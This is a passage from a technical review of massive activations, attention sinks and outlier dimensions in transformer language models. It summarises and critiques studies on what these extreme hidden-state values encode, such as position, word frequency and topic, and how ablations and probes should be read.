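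Measurements of real hidden states support this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the hidden states of spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B had different directions before the block that creates the massive activations, but nearly the same direction after it, with cosine similarity close to 1. Shi and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token, so the first token is an actual piece of the text. Across inputs from several tasks, the first token's hidden state still had almost the same length and direction throughout the middle layers.

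Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same vector at every spike token. But the small entries are still in the raw hidden state, because RMSNorm changes only the copy that goes into a block. These entries can preserve information about the word until a late block cancels the massive values and restores the small entries' normal share of the vector. The model presumably relies on this information, since it has to predict the second token from the first token's final state.

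This also makes the zeroing experiment harder to interpret. Zeroing the massive values removes a constant, but it also stops RMSNorm from shrinking the token's other entries, so they reach the next block at about 1 instead of 0.004, more than 200 times larger. We can't tell from the experiment which of these two changes causes the collapse.

### How a constant vector serves attention sinks

The constant vector's best-established use is in attention. Each attention head compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. It turns the resulting scores into positive weights and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. The weights must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, when no token is worth attending to, the weight collects at a token with little content, usually the first.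 Under the definition in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, a token is a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little meaning.

A spike token is well suited to this role because its key hardly changes. In LLaMA2-7B, the normalised vector has two sizeable entries, so the key in any head is approximately

$$k_{\text{spike}} \approx 55.1\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the head's key matrix for the two massive dimensions, with RMSNorm's learned weights folded in. Neither row depends on the text. During training, a head can therefore learn queries that reliably match this key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with attention sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike tokens' keys than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In heads without sinks, they found no such preference.

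A spike token can receive most of the attention without an enormous difference in score. In the 2024 study, scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative once massive activations had appeared, while scores for spike tokens were slightly positive. Suppose the spike token scores 1 and each of 500 ordinary tokens scores −6. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the spike token gets $e^{1}/(e^{1}+500\,e^{-6})$, or about 69% of the attention.

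What the head then retrieves from the sink is nearly constant as well. Sun and colleagues split the attention output for token $k$ into two parts,

$$\sum_{i\le k} p_{ki}v_i=\sum_{i\in C}p_{ki}v_i+\sum_{i\notin C}p_{ki}v_i,$$

where $p_{ki}$ is the weight on token $i$, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $C$ is the set of spike tokens. With the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contained "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical for all the tokens that they plotted, and at a given layer it was also very similar across four other prompts. Attention to the word "Summer" therefore adds a fixed vector that has little to do with summer.

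Interventions show that massive activations cause attention sinks in some models. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped three massive dimensions in Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared. GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, which use an older normalisation step called LayerNorm, produce their sinks by other means.

### Why one huge token compresses the hidden states

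Massive activations also change the geometry of a text's hidden states taken together. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a sufficiently large token forces them into a nearly one-dimensional shape. Stack the hidden states of a text's $T$ tokens as the rows $x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}$ of a matrix $X$, with the massive activations in $x_0$. Define

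$$M=\|x_0\|^2,\qquad R=\sum_{i\ne 0}\|x_i\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The number $\alpha$ is 0 if all other tokens are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The theorem concerns the largest singular value of $X$, written $\sigma_1$, whose square is the most squared length that the rows can have along any single direction:

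$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

The proof needs only one step. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1, any particular choice of $v$ gives a lower bound. Choosing the direction of the first token, $v=x_0/\|x_0\|$, gives

$$\|Xv\|^2=\sum_i\frac{(x_i^\top x_0)^2}{\|x_0\|^2}=\|x_0\|^2+\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i=M+\alpha R.$$

The total squared length of all rows is $M+R$. Writing $c=M/R$, the share that lies along the dominant direction is therefore at least

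$$p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

In the simplified LLaMA2-7B example, the first token has a squared length of about 8.81 million, while an ordinary token with 4,096 entries of 0.2 has a squared length of about 164. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the other 999 add up to about 164,000, so $c$ is about 54. Even with $\alpha=0$, at least 98.2% of the total squared length lies along one direction. A second spike token would strengthen the effect because it points the same way as the first, which raises $\alpha$.

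Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also bound the entropy of the singular values, a measure of how evenly the squared length is spread over different directions:

$$H(X)\le p\log\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p},$$

where $r$ is the number of non-zero singular values. In the example, with $r=1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, this limits the entropy to 0.22, compared with a maximum of 6.9 for a perfectly even spread. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the bound.

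The "compression" in the theorem describes the whole matrix, including the huge first row, and doesn't show how much information any other token's hidden state holds. Without the first row, the remaining states may be spread over many directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes on question-answering and sentiment tasks did best in the middle layers, where the compression is strongest. They suggest that compression helps such tasks by discarding irrelevant detail, but the theorem doesn't establish that, since one token's huge hidden state is enough to produce the low entropy.

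They also tested the causal claim by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads whose attention to the start token averaged at least 30% fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia-410M, a similar intervention in layers 5 to 7 removed the compression but not the sinks, which fits Li's finding that this model produces its sinks differently. Removing the block's entire output for the start token is less precise than clamping three dimensions.

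### Can a model do without them?

A trained LLaMA model's performance collapses without its massive activations, but other language models may not need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing only the normalisation.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity | Heads with attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RMSNorm before each block | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
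| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Extra output RMSNorm, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

An extra RMSNorm on the output limits how much a block can add to the hidden state. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a huge entry no longer shrinks the others. With these changes, the largest activation fell by 86% to 98%, while perplexity stayed about the same or improved slightly. Most of the attention sinks survived. The first token still served as the sink in the DynamicTanh model, so the model must have distinguished it from other tokens in some other way.

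Massive activations can also grow while attention sinks become less common. When the same team excluded the first 1,024 positions from the training objective, the largest activation rose to 38,470, but the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. Massive activations are thus one way of producing attention sinks, but neither requires the other.

Sun and colleagues had earlier tried giving a model the constant directly. They trained a small GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that did not belong to any token:

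$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the actual tokens. The model formed no massive activations, matched the validation score of an ordinary GPT-2, and sent most of its attention to the extra key. Massive activations still formed in two simpler versions, one with $k'$ and $v'$ both fixed at zero and one with only an extra value vector. This suggests that the model needs both somewhere to send its attention and a constant to retrieve from there. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are consistent with this. Their heads have a learned option to attend to nothing, but without a value vector, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at the start token.

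Gates are another substitute. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, a gate that scaled each head's output according to the current hidden state reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 6.4% and nearly eliminated the massive activations. A gate that depended only on position left the share at 41.1%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks let a head reduce its contribution depending on the context. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that a gate weakened both sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received about 30% of the attention. The placement of the gate may explain the difference.

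Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reached the opposite conclusion about whether massive activations are necessary. Vemula split the running sum into two streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model makes its prediction. If massive activations arise only because a single stream has to do both jobs, the protected stream should have none. In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed an outlier in the same dimension as the working stream, which was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. Penalising frequent writing to the protected stream raised that ratio to 4.7.

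This shows that splitting the stream does not remove the outliers, but it is weak evidence that models need them. Another model in the same study, which normalised its queries and keys, had no meaningful loss in perplexity even though its most prominent dimension was only 0.13 times as large at the first token as on average. The outliers were also modest, with the largest dimension in the standard 290-million-parameter model averaging 28 times the median. That dimension was about equally large at the first token and elsewhere, so it resembles an outlier dimension more than a massive activation.

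### What could still carry information

The remaining possibilities are the size of the massive activations, the amount of attention that other tokens pay to them, and their location.

The sizes of massive activations can carry very little information about the text. A token's massive entries keep a nearly fixed ratio, so together they can carry only about one number. RMSNorm then removes most of the variation in that number, and the LLaMA2 models perform just as well when the massive activations are replaced with their means. Mao and colleagues also produced massive activations with random tokens, so the text doesn't have to make sense for them to appear.

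Shi and colleagues argue that this constancy is partly a handicap, because a fixed key makes attention less responsive to the input. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they zeroed the 10% of dimensions with the largest RMSNorm weights in the first token's input to each later attention block. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.43% to 64.91%. This small gain only weakly supports their argument. Zeroing all the dimensions cut accuracy to 37.89%, but a model fine-tuned with all of them zeroed reached 62.24%. This recovery is more informative, because it suggests that the model can learn to replace most of what the first token provides.

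The attention a sink receives varies with the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts from a set of 20,000 and found that sink strength in the middle and last layers differed between them, although massive activations always appear at the same layer in a given model. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes a use for such differences, in which a sink catches the attention of some tokens and adds a shared component to their hidden states, and later layers can use this component as a tag to treat those tokens as a group. The sink's value vector can be constant in this proposal, because it can still mark some tokens and not others if they attend to the sink by different amounts. The information would then come from the attending tokens and end up in their hidden states, while the massive activation would stay constant.

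Massive activations are most likely to carry information about the text through their location. A massive activation at the first position reflects only that position, since over 98% of the vocabulary produces one there in the models tested. Elsewhere, their location depends on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the second token with a massive activation is the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at tokens such as "2" only in certain contexts, such as dates and years, so a token's identity does not fully determine whether it has one.

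Still, this is a small amount of information. If the first period falls in the first 64 tokens, its location can carry at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits for the whole text, and it doesn't show where later sentences end. The location of massive activations is also an unreliable guide to structure. In Mixtral-8x7B, Sun and colleagues found that putting a start token in front of the same text moved some massive activations to that token.

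## What do dimensions that are large at most tokens encode?

Outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few. Nearly every hidden state given to a probe therefore contains large values in the outlier dimensions. Researchers have proposed that these dimensions encode a token's position, how common a word is, or the topic of the text. Much of the evidence comes from measures on which a dimension with the same value at every token would also score highly.

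To see the problem, split the value of dimension $j$ at token $t$ into two parts,

$$h_{t,j} = \mu_j + \delta_{t,j},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the dimension's average over many tokens and $\delta_{t,j}$ is the deviation at this one. A large $\mu_j$ is enough to make a dimension an outlier, but only $\delta_{t,j}$ differs between tokens, so only $\delta_{t,j}$ can tell a probe anything about them. A dimension that is always 100 carries no information. One that is 100 at nouns and 101 at verbs separates the two perfectly, although the difference is only 1% of its size.

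### Position

Luo and colleagues argued from BERT and RoBERTa that dimensions that are large at most tokens encode position. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the highest value in every hidden state they examined, and dimension 77 had the lowest in 88% of them. Both models, like GPT-2, add a learned position vector to each token embedding, and the same dimensions stand out in these vectors. In BERT, dimension 557 has the lowest value in the vector for the first position. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 has the highest value in 99.8% of the vectors from the fourth position onwards.

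This suggests where the large values come from, but a value can come from a positional embedding without encoding position. If dimension 588 gets a similar boost at almost every position, that boost is mostly constant. In BERT, only the first position's vector has an extreme value in dimension 557, yet that dimension is extreme at nearly every token. Luo and colleagues attribute the spread to layer normalisation, whose learned weight for dimension 557 is unusually large. All tokens share that weight, so it can make the dimension large everywhere but can't by itself distinguish one position from another.

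More direct evidence comes from their position probe. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state, with one output for each of 300 possible positions. They then scored how much each dimension contributed to the prediction:

$$c(i) = |w_i\, v_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the probe's weight on dimension $i$ and $v_i$ is the dimension's value. They included the value because a large weight has little effect on a dimension that is close to zero. Dimension 557 had the highest contribution in BERT at every layer, and dimension 588 had the highest in RoBERTa.

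But a dimension that is constant across tokens can also get a high contribution score. Suppose a dimension is −10 at every token, and the probe's weights on it are −0.5 for position 3 and −0.3 for position 4. At every token, it adds 5 to the score for position 3 and 3 to the score for position 4. Now suppose another dimension is 0.5 at position 3 and −0.5 at position 4, with a weight of 2 for position 3. The probe can use only this second dimension to distinguish the two positions, even though it adds just 1 to the score for position 3 when the probe reads the token there.

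A constant was also useful to the probe because the probe had no bias term, the constant that a classifier normally adds to each output to reflect how common each label is. Early positions are more common than late ones because few sentences reach forty tokens. A large, steady dimension can replace the missing bias, and Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little between tokens. Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation of $v_i$ would have been a better measure, as would training a probe on that dimension alone.

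They also trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with positional embeddings and one without. In the first, dimension 81 was the highest entry in 83% of hidden states. The second had no such dimension. This is only weak evidence that positional embeddings cause outlier dimensions, because the second model barely works and may lack them for many other reasons. Its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first. RoBERTa processes the whole text at once and has no other way to tell word order, so without positional embeddings its input is just an unordered collection of words.

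Outlier dimensions also appear in later models that don't use positional embeddings of this kind. Llama 3 8B adds no positional vector to its hidden states, yet Macocco and colleagues found 12 outlier dimensions in its last layer. The position hypothesis can therefore, at best, explain outlier dimensions in BERT-like models. Removing the outlier dimensions also wouldn't stop a probe from using position, since other dimensions can encode it too.

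### The frequency of the word being read

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, linked outlier dimensions to how often a word occurs in the training data. They studied dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT, and dimensions 77 and 588 in RoBERTa, which Luo and colleagues also studied. Like Kovaleva and colleagues, they chose dimensions by their normalisation weights, but they kept only those whose removal badly damaged the model. Zeroing the normalisation parameters for both BERT dimensions, 48 numbers out of 110 million, reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing two random dimensions had no effect.

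When BERT was run on Wikipedia text, the size of each of these dimensions at a token correlated with the token's frequency in data similar to BERT's training data. The correlations were much higher than for random dimensions, and they varied by layer. For dimension 381, the correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, it was strongest in the early layers, but removing the dimension did the most damage in layers near the end. RoBERTa showed the same two patterns, with dimension 588 resembling 381 and dimension 77 resembling 308.

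This correlation is better evidence than a contribution score because a constant doesn't correlate with anything, so it shows that $\delta_{t,j}$ varies with word frequency. The overall pattern remained when Puccetti and colleagues excluded BERT's special start and separator tokens, which could have produced the correlation on their own because they are very frequent and the start token always comes first. But frequent words also tend to be short function words, so a dimension that tracked grammatical category would show a similar correlation.

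They then tested whether word frequency causes the outliers by training three smaller BERT models on altered text.

| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy after removing one outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% or 78.8%, depending on the dimension |
| A separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after sentences, with half the occurrences of common words replaced by random rare words | 76.8% | 75.8% or 74.4%, depending on the dimension |

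In the third model, where common words were less dominant, no single dimension was nearly as important, which fits the frequency hypothesis. However, the model still developed two outlier dimensions, so the change mainly reduced how much it relied on them. Replacing words at random also damages the grammar and meaning of the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker effect may partly reflect a weaker model. The second model is harder to explain because its outlier dimension mattered more, even though it saw about a tenth as many separators, which are among the most frequent tokens. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model depended more on this dimension because it had only one.

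Word frequency also can't explain every outlier dimension, because some occur in a model that has no vocabulary. Puccetti and colleagues found two in an image model that takes patches of pixels as input, and removing both reduced its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

The dimensions may matter because of their role in attention. In BERT, many heads attend mostly to special tokens and punctuation, and this pattern disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues removed both dimensions. Tokens with larger values in these dimensions also tended to receive more attention. Massive activations support attention sinks in a similar way, but the values in these dimensions are large at nearly every token and larger still at some.

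### The frequency of the word being predicted

Macocco and colleagues also found a link to frequency, but to the frequency of the next token. They had their eight models predict the token after each of their 50,000 passages, then repeated the test with the last layer's outlier dimensions set to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, all dimensions | Accuracy, outliers removed | Distinct tokens predicted, all dimensions | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers removed |
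|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

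In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions made predictions less accurate and more varied. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

The explanation lies in how a model scores possible next tokens. It multiplies each dimension of the last hidden state by a learned output weight and adds up the results. The score for token $k$ therefore splits into a contribution from the set $O$ of outlier dimensions and one from the rest:

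$$z_k = \sum_{i\in O} h_i u_{k,i} + \sum_{i\notin O} h_i u_{k,i}.$$

Here $u_{k,i}$ is the output weight that connects dimension $i$ to token $k$. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the scores of favoured tokens such as "the" when the model predicts them, and about as much to "the" when the model predicts "States". Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, an advantage of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148. The other 5,084 dimensions have to outweigh this advantage whenever a rarer word fits better.

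Macocco and colleagues conclude that these dimensions act like a constant term that favours frequent tokens. Most of this effect comes from $\mu_j$, which is the same in every context. As with massive activations, zeroing shows that the model depends on the value, but not that the value carries much information about the particular text. The values do vary somewhat, and in many outlier dimensions they correlate with the frequency of the token the model predicts next. A probe could use this to detect whether a common word is likely to come next.

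The learned weights help explain why these values stay high. In Pythia-12B, the second-strongest output direction of the last feed-forward block has unusually large entries in 43 of the 5,120 dimensions. Of these 43, 25 are among the 36 outliers, an overlap that is essentially impossible by chance. The final normalisation step also has large weights or biases for many of the same dimensions.

Snapshots from the training of Pythia-12B show that the model predicted frequent words too often before it had dimensions dedicated to them. After 500 steps it had one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference to accuracy, but the model already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often. Many outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000, but by 5.4 points at step 64,000.

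OPT-13B, Gemma 2 9B and StableLM 12B don't fit this account. In OPT and Gemma, removing the outlier dimensions barely changes accuracy, and their combined contribution to the scores is close to zero even for the tokens they seem to promote. StableLM does depend on its outlier dimensions, but removing them makes its predictions far less varied, the opposite of what happens in the other models. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the dimensions in OPT and Gemma may serve a purpose closer to that of massive activations, but did not test this.

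### Topic

The newest proposal is that large dimensions encode what a text is about. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, worked mainly with Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen3-8B and used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the dimensions by an importance score:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,n}\big|a_j^{(l,n)}\big|, \qquad a_j^{(l,n)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{t,j}^{(l,n)}.$$

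Here $a_j^{(l,n)}$ is the dimension's average value over the $T$ tokens of prompt $n$ at layer $l$. The score is the mean absolute value of these averages over all $N$ prompts and $L$ layers. It is therefore high for dimensions with a large constant value, and deviations that cancel out within a prompt don't affect it. In Gemma, the 100 highest-scoring dimensions included, on average, 89% of the roughly ten dimensions whose removal most reduced accuracy.

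Roh and colleagues then assigned a role to each high-ranking Gemma dimension based on the tokens where it was largest. Dimension 334 ranked first in both biology and mathematics. They describe it as a marker of the subject because it was large at words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "lipids" in biology questions and "mathematics" and "probability" in mathematics questions. They link dimension 1046 to numbers and symbols, and dimension 2106 to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation".

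The actual values make the case for dimension 334 much weaker. In a question about cellular respiration, its average over the layers was 2,048 at the start token, 324 at the first word, "The", and 147 at "biology". In a prompt of 200 tokens, a dimension with the same start-token value and zeros everywhere else would average about 10 over the tokens. That is nearly enough for tenth place in biology, where the tenth-ranked dimension scored 10.97 and the average dimension 1.17. Dimension 535 comes close to this pattern. It ranked sixth in biology, with a value of 932 at the start token and at most about 15 at the words that activated it most strongly.

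But the start token doesn't explain the rank of dimension 334. Its score in biology was 115, so it must average about 105 over the other tokens of a 200-token prompt. It is therefore an outlier dimension that also has a value as large as a massive activation. The 147 at "biology" is not very striking against an average of 105. In a question about lipids, the dimension was 148 at "lipids" but also 121 at "the", 118 at "questions" and 116 at a question mark.

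The difference between "lipids" and "the" may still be informative, but topic isn't the only possible explanation. "Lipids" is also a rarer word and a noun. A dimension that was slightly higher at rare nouns would pick out biology words in biology questions and mathematics words in mathematics questions. Roh and colleagues found this pattern. Of the 100 tokens where dimension 334 was highest, 84% were biological terms in the biology set and 53% were mathematical terms in the mathematics set. They used a language model to label the tokens, told it to prefer subject-specific labels, and did not compare these shares with the shares among all tokens in the prompts.

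Dimension 1046 shows a different problem with inferring a dimension's role from its highest values. In a question about a triangle, its highest value was 0.4, at the digit "2", and its tenth-highest was −6.3. The dimension was negative at almost every token and rose to around zero at some digits. This rise could be a useful signal for numbers, but the importance score selected the dimension for its large negative values at other tokens.

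The evidence for dimension 2106 is better. Biological terms made up 73% of its top tokens in biology, while general words made up 54% in mathematics. Its variance was 80 in biology questions and 34 in mathematics questions, so the part of its activation that varies between tokens depends on the subject.

### What masking and steering add

Roh and colleagues also set single dimensions to zero at every layer. Masking the most damaging dimension for each subject reduced average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. They interpret this as evidence that the dimensions perform important functions in each subject. But masking a dimension that holds a massive activation damages the model whatever else the dimension encodes. In Qwen3-8B, masking each of the two top-scoring dimensions reduced accuracy by 38 and 50 percentage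 points, while masking the fifth reduced it by only 0.2. We would expect such a large difference if the first two held massive activations. Leaving the start token untouched, or replacing the dimension with its mean at each position, would separate the damage from removing a massive activation from the effect of removing other information in the dimension.

A second, more informative control suggests some specialisation by subject. In Gemma, masking the dimension ranked third for a subject reduced accuracy by 5.2 points, whereas masking the third-ranked dimension from a random other subject reduced it by 1.9. At rank 10, the losses were 3.4 and 1.8 points. (The paper also gives the 5.2-point loss for rank 2, so one of the labels is presumably wrong.) The comparison leaves out the top-ranked dimension, and dimension 334 ranked first in both biology and mathematics, so it provides little evidence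 on whether dimension 334 encodes the topic.

Finally, they tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. For each subject, they took the average hidden state on questions that Gemma answered correctly and subtracted the average on those it answered wrongly. Adding this difference in every dimension raised accuracy by 1.51 points on average, while adding it only in the highest-scoring dimensions raised accuracy by 3.09 points. The restricted version did better in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

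Much of this advantage came from choosing the best settings for each subject. The restricted method could use from 100 to 500 dimensions, and Roh and colleagues reported the best result for each subject. The average gain was 1.47 points with the number fixed at 100, slightly less than from steering all dimensions, and 2.07 with it fixed at 500. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one question changes a subject's score by 2 points. The steering vector represents the difference between right and wrong answers within a subject, not the difference between subjects. The experiment shows that large dimensions can be useful places to intervene, but it is only indirect evidence that they encode topic.

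### Task labels after fine-tuning

An outlier dimension can also carry information learned during fine-tuning. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then classified each text only by whether the highest-variance dimension's value was above or below a threshold.

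In GPT-2, this rule did almost as well as the full model, averaging 79.7% accuracy against 81.9%. On film reviews the difference was less than 0.1 points. The rule did much worse in RoBERTa, where accuracy fell from 88.2% to 71.2%, and in BERT, where it fell from 83.6% to 69.4%. If guessing scores 50%, RoBERTa lost about 44% of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 7% for GPT-2. Rudman and colleagues warn against generalising from one model to another. Even within BERT, the highest-variance dimension is not always the best choice. On a question-answering task, using that dimension lost more than a fifth of the full model's accuracy, while using the one with the fifth-highest variance lost only 0.56%.

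They defined an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average. This selects for a large $\delta_{t,j}$, whereas the criterion of Macocco and colleagues can select a dimension that hardly varies. The variance definition also makes the result less surprising, because fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, and any dimension that separates them widely gains variance. But this can't fully explain the result for GPT-2, whose three highest-variance dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. The model seems to have reused dimensions that already varied a lot, though the experiment does not show that they encoded sentiment beforehand.

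### Large values in queries and keys

Some papers use "massive values" for something outside the hidden state altogether. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, studied the query and key vectors that attention heads compute from the hidden state. For each head $h$ and query dimension $d$, they combined the values over all $S$ tokens and called the result massive if it was more than five times the average for that head:

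$$M_{h,d}=\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{S} Q_{s,h,d}^2} \;>\; \frac{5}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} M_{h,d'}.$$

These values are large in the same dimension across the whole text, so they resemble outlier dimensions more than massive activations. But dimension 100 of a query is different from dimension 100 of the hidden state, and a probe trained on hidden states doesn't use query values directly.

Jin and colleagues attribute them to rotary position embeddings, the method by which most recent models encode position. The model groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions. One pair's contribution to the attention score has the form

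$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((m-n)\theta+\varphi\big),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the two positions, $\theta$ is the pair's rotation per token, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. In LLaMA2-7B, the fastest pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. A large value in a slow pair therefore contributes almost the same amount at any ordinary distance. Jin and colleagues found the massive values concentrated in these slow pairs, and they found none in GPT-2 or OPT, which don't use rotary embeddings. On this account, position encoding causes the values, but the values themselves mostly carry information that doesn't depend on position.

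They also claim that models need these values more for understanding information in the prompt than for recalling facts from training. Disrupting them in Llama 3 8B cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76.9% to 4.0%, and the model could no longer reliably find a password hidden in a text. Accuracy on questions about which country a city is in fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%.

The contrast may be partly due to how the tasks are scored. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 11.0%. A model that no longer understood the reviews but still answered would score about 50% by guessing, so this model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its output had also become highly repetitive. Moreover, Jin and colleagues replaced the massive values with the average of the entire query tensor, which is probably close to zero, rather than with each dimension's own average. Like zeroing a massive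 activation, this removes the constant along with any information.

Massive values can survive without rotary embeddings, as a modified version of LLaMA2-7B shows. Its developers removed the embeddings from the trained model, then trained it further to work without them. On ten short texts, it had 39% fewer massive values in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys than the original. Zeroing these values raised its perplexity from 1.5 to 23, and the original's from 1.3 to about 1,500. In a test with 20 prompts, zeroing them cut the original's success at finding a hidden password from 100% to zero, while the modified model's stayed at 60%. The modified model therefore depends much less on the massive values. Because both models first learned with rotary embeddings, these results don't establish whether the values would have formed without them.

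### Which findings can hold together?

Position and frequency can both help explain the same dimension. RoBERTa's positional embeddings may supply much of the constant part of dimensions 77 and 588, while word frequency explains part of the variation around it. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms may play a role, because the two dimensions matter most at different depths.

The two frequency findings are also compatible, because they concern different words and mostly different dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found that correlations with the frequency of the word being read were strongest in the early and middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa. Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of models that predict the next word, where most of the outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

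The effects of removing these dimensions are harder to reconcile. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicts frequent words more often without its outlier dimensions, while most of the models Macocco and colleagues studied predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the models and in how the two studies choose dimensions. The layers at which the dimensions are removed may also matter. Puccetti and colleagues disabled them at every layer, which also disrupted attention, and a model that can't use context well may default to common words. Macocco and colleagues zeroed them only at the last layer, which leaves the earlier processing intact.

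Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning the models. Removing the outlier dimensions changed accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews by at most half a percentage point. Rudman and colleagues could classify the same kind of reviews from a single dimension of GPT-2, but only after fine-tuning. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models differ and fine-tuning may have encoded the sentiment label in a dimension that did not encode it before.

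Topic and frequency are harder to tell apart, because the words that reveal a topic are usually rarer than the words around them. Another of Gemma's high-ranking dimensions, 1068, is largest at words such as "the", "is" and "to", as expected if it tracks frequency or grammatical category. To test whether dimension 334 encodes topic, one could replace "lipids" in a biology question with an equally rare noun from another subject and compare the dimension's values at the two words. If both values were equally high, rarity or word class would be enough to explain them.

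## How do extreme values affect linear and non-linear probes?

Extreme values can keep a probe from finding information that the hidden states contain, and they can let one token or a few dimensions determine the result. The harm depends on the type of probe and on how researchers rescale the hidden states before training it.

### The main types of probe

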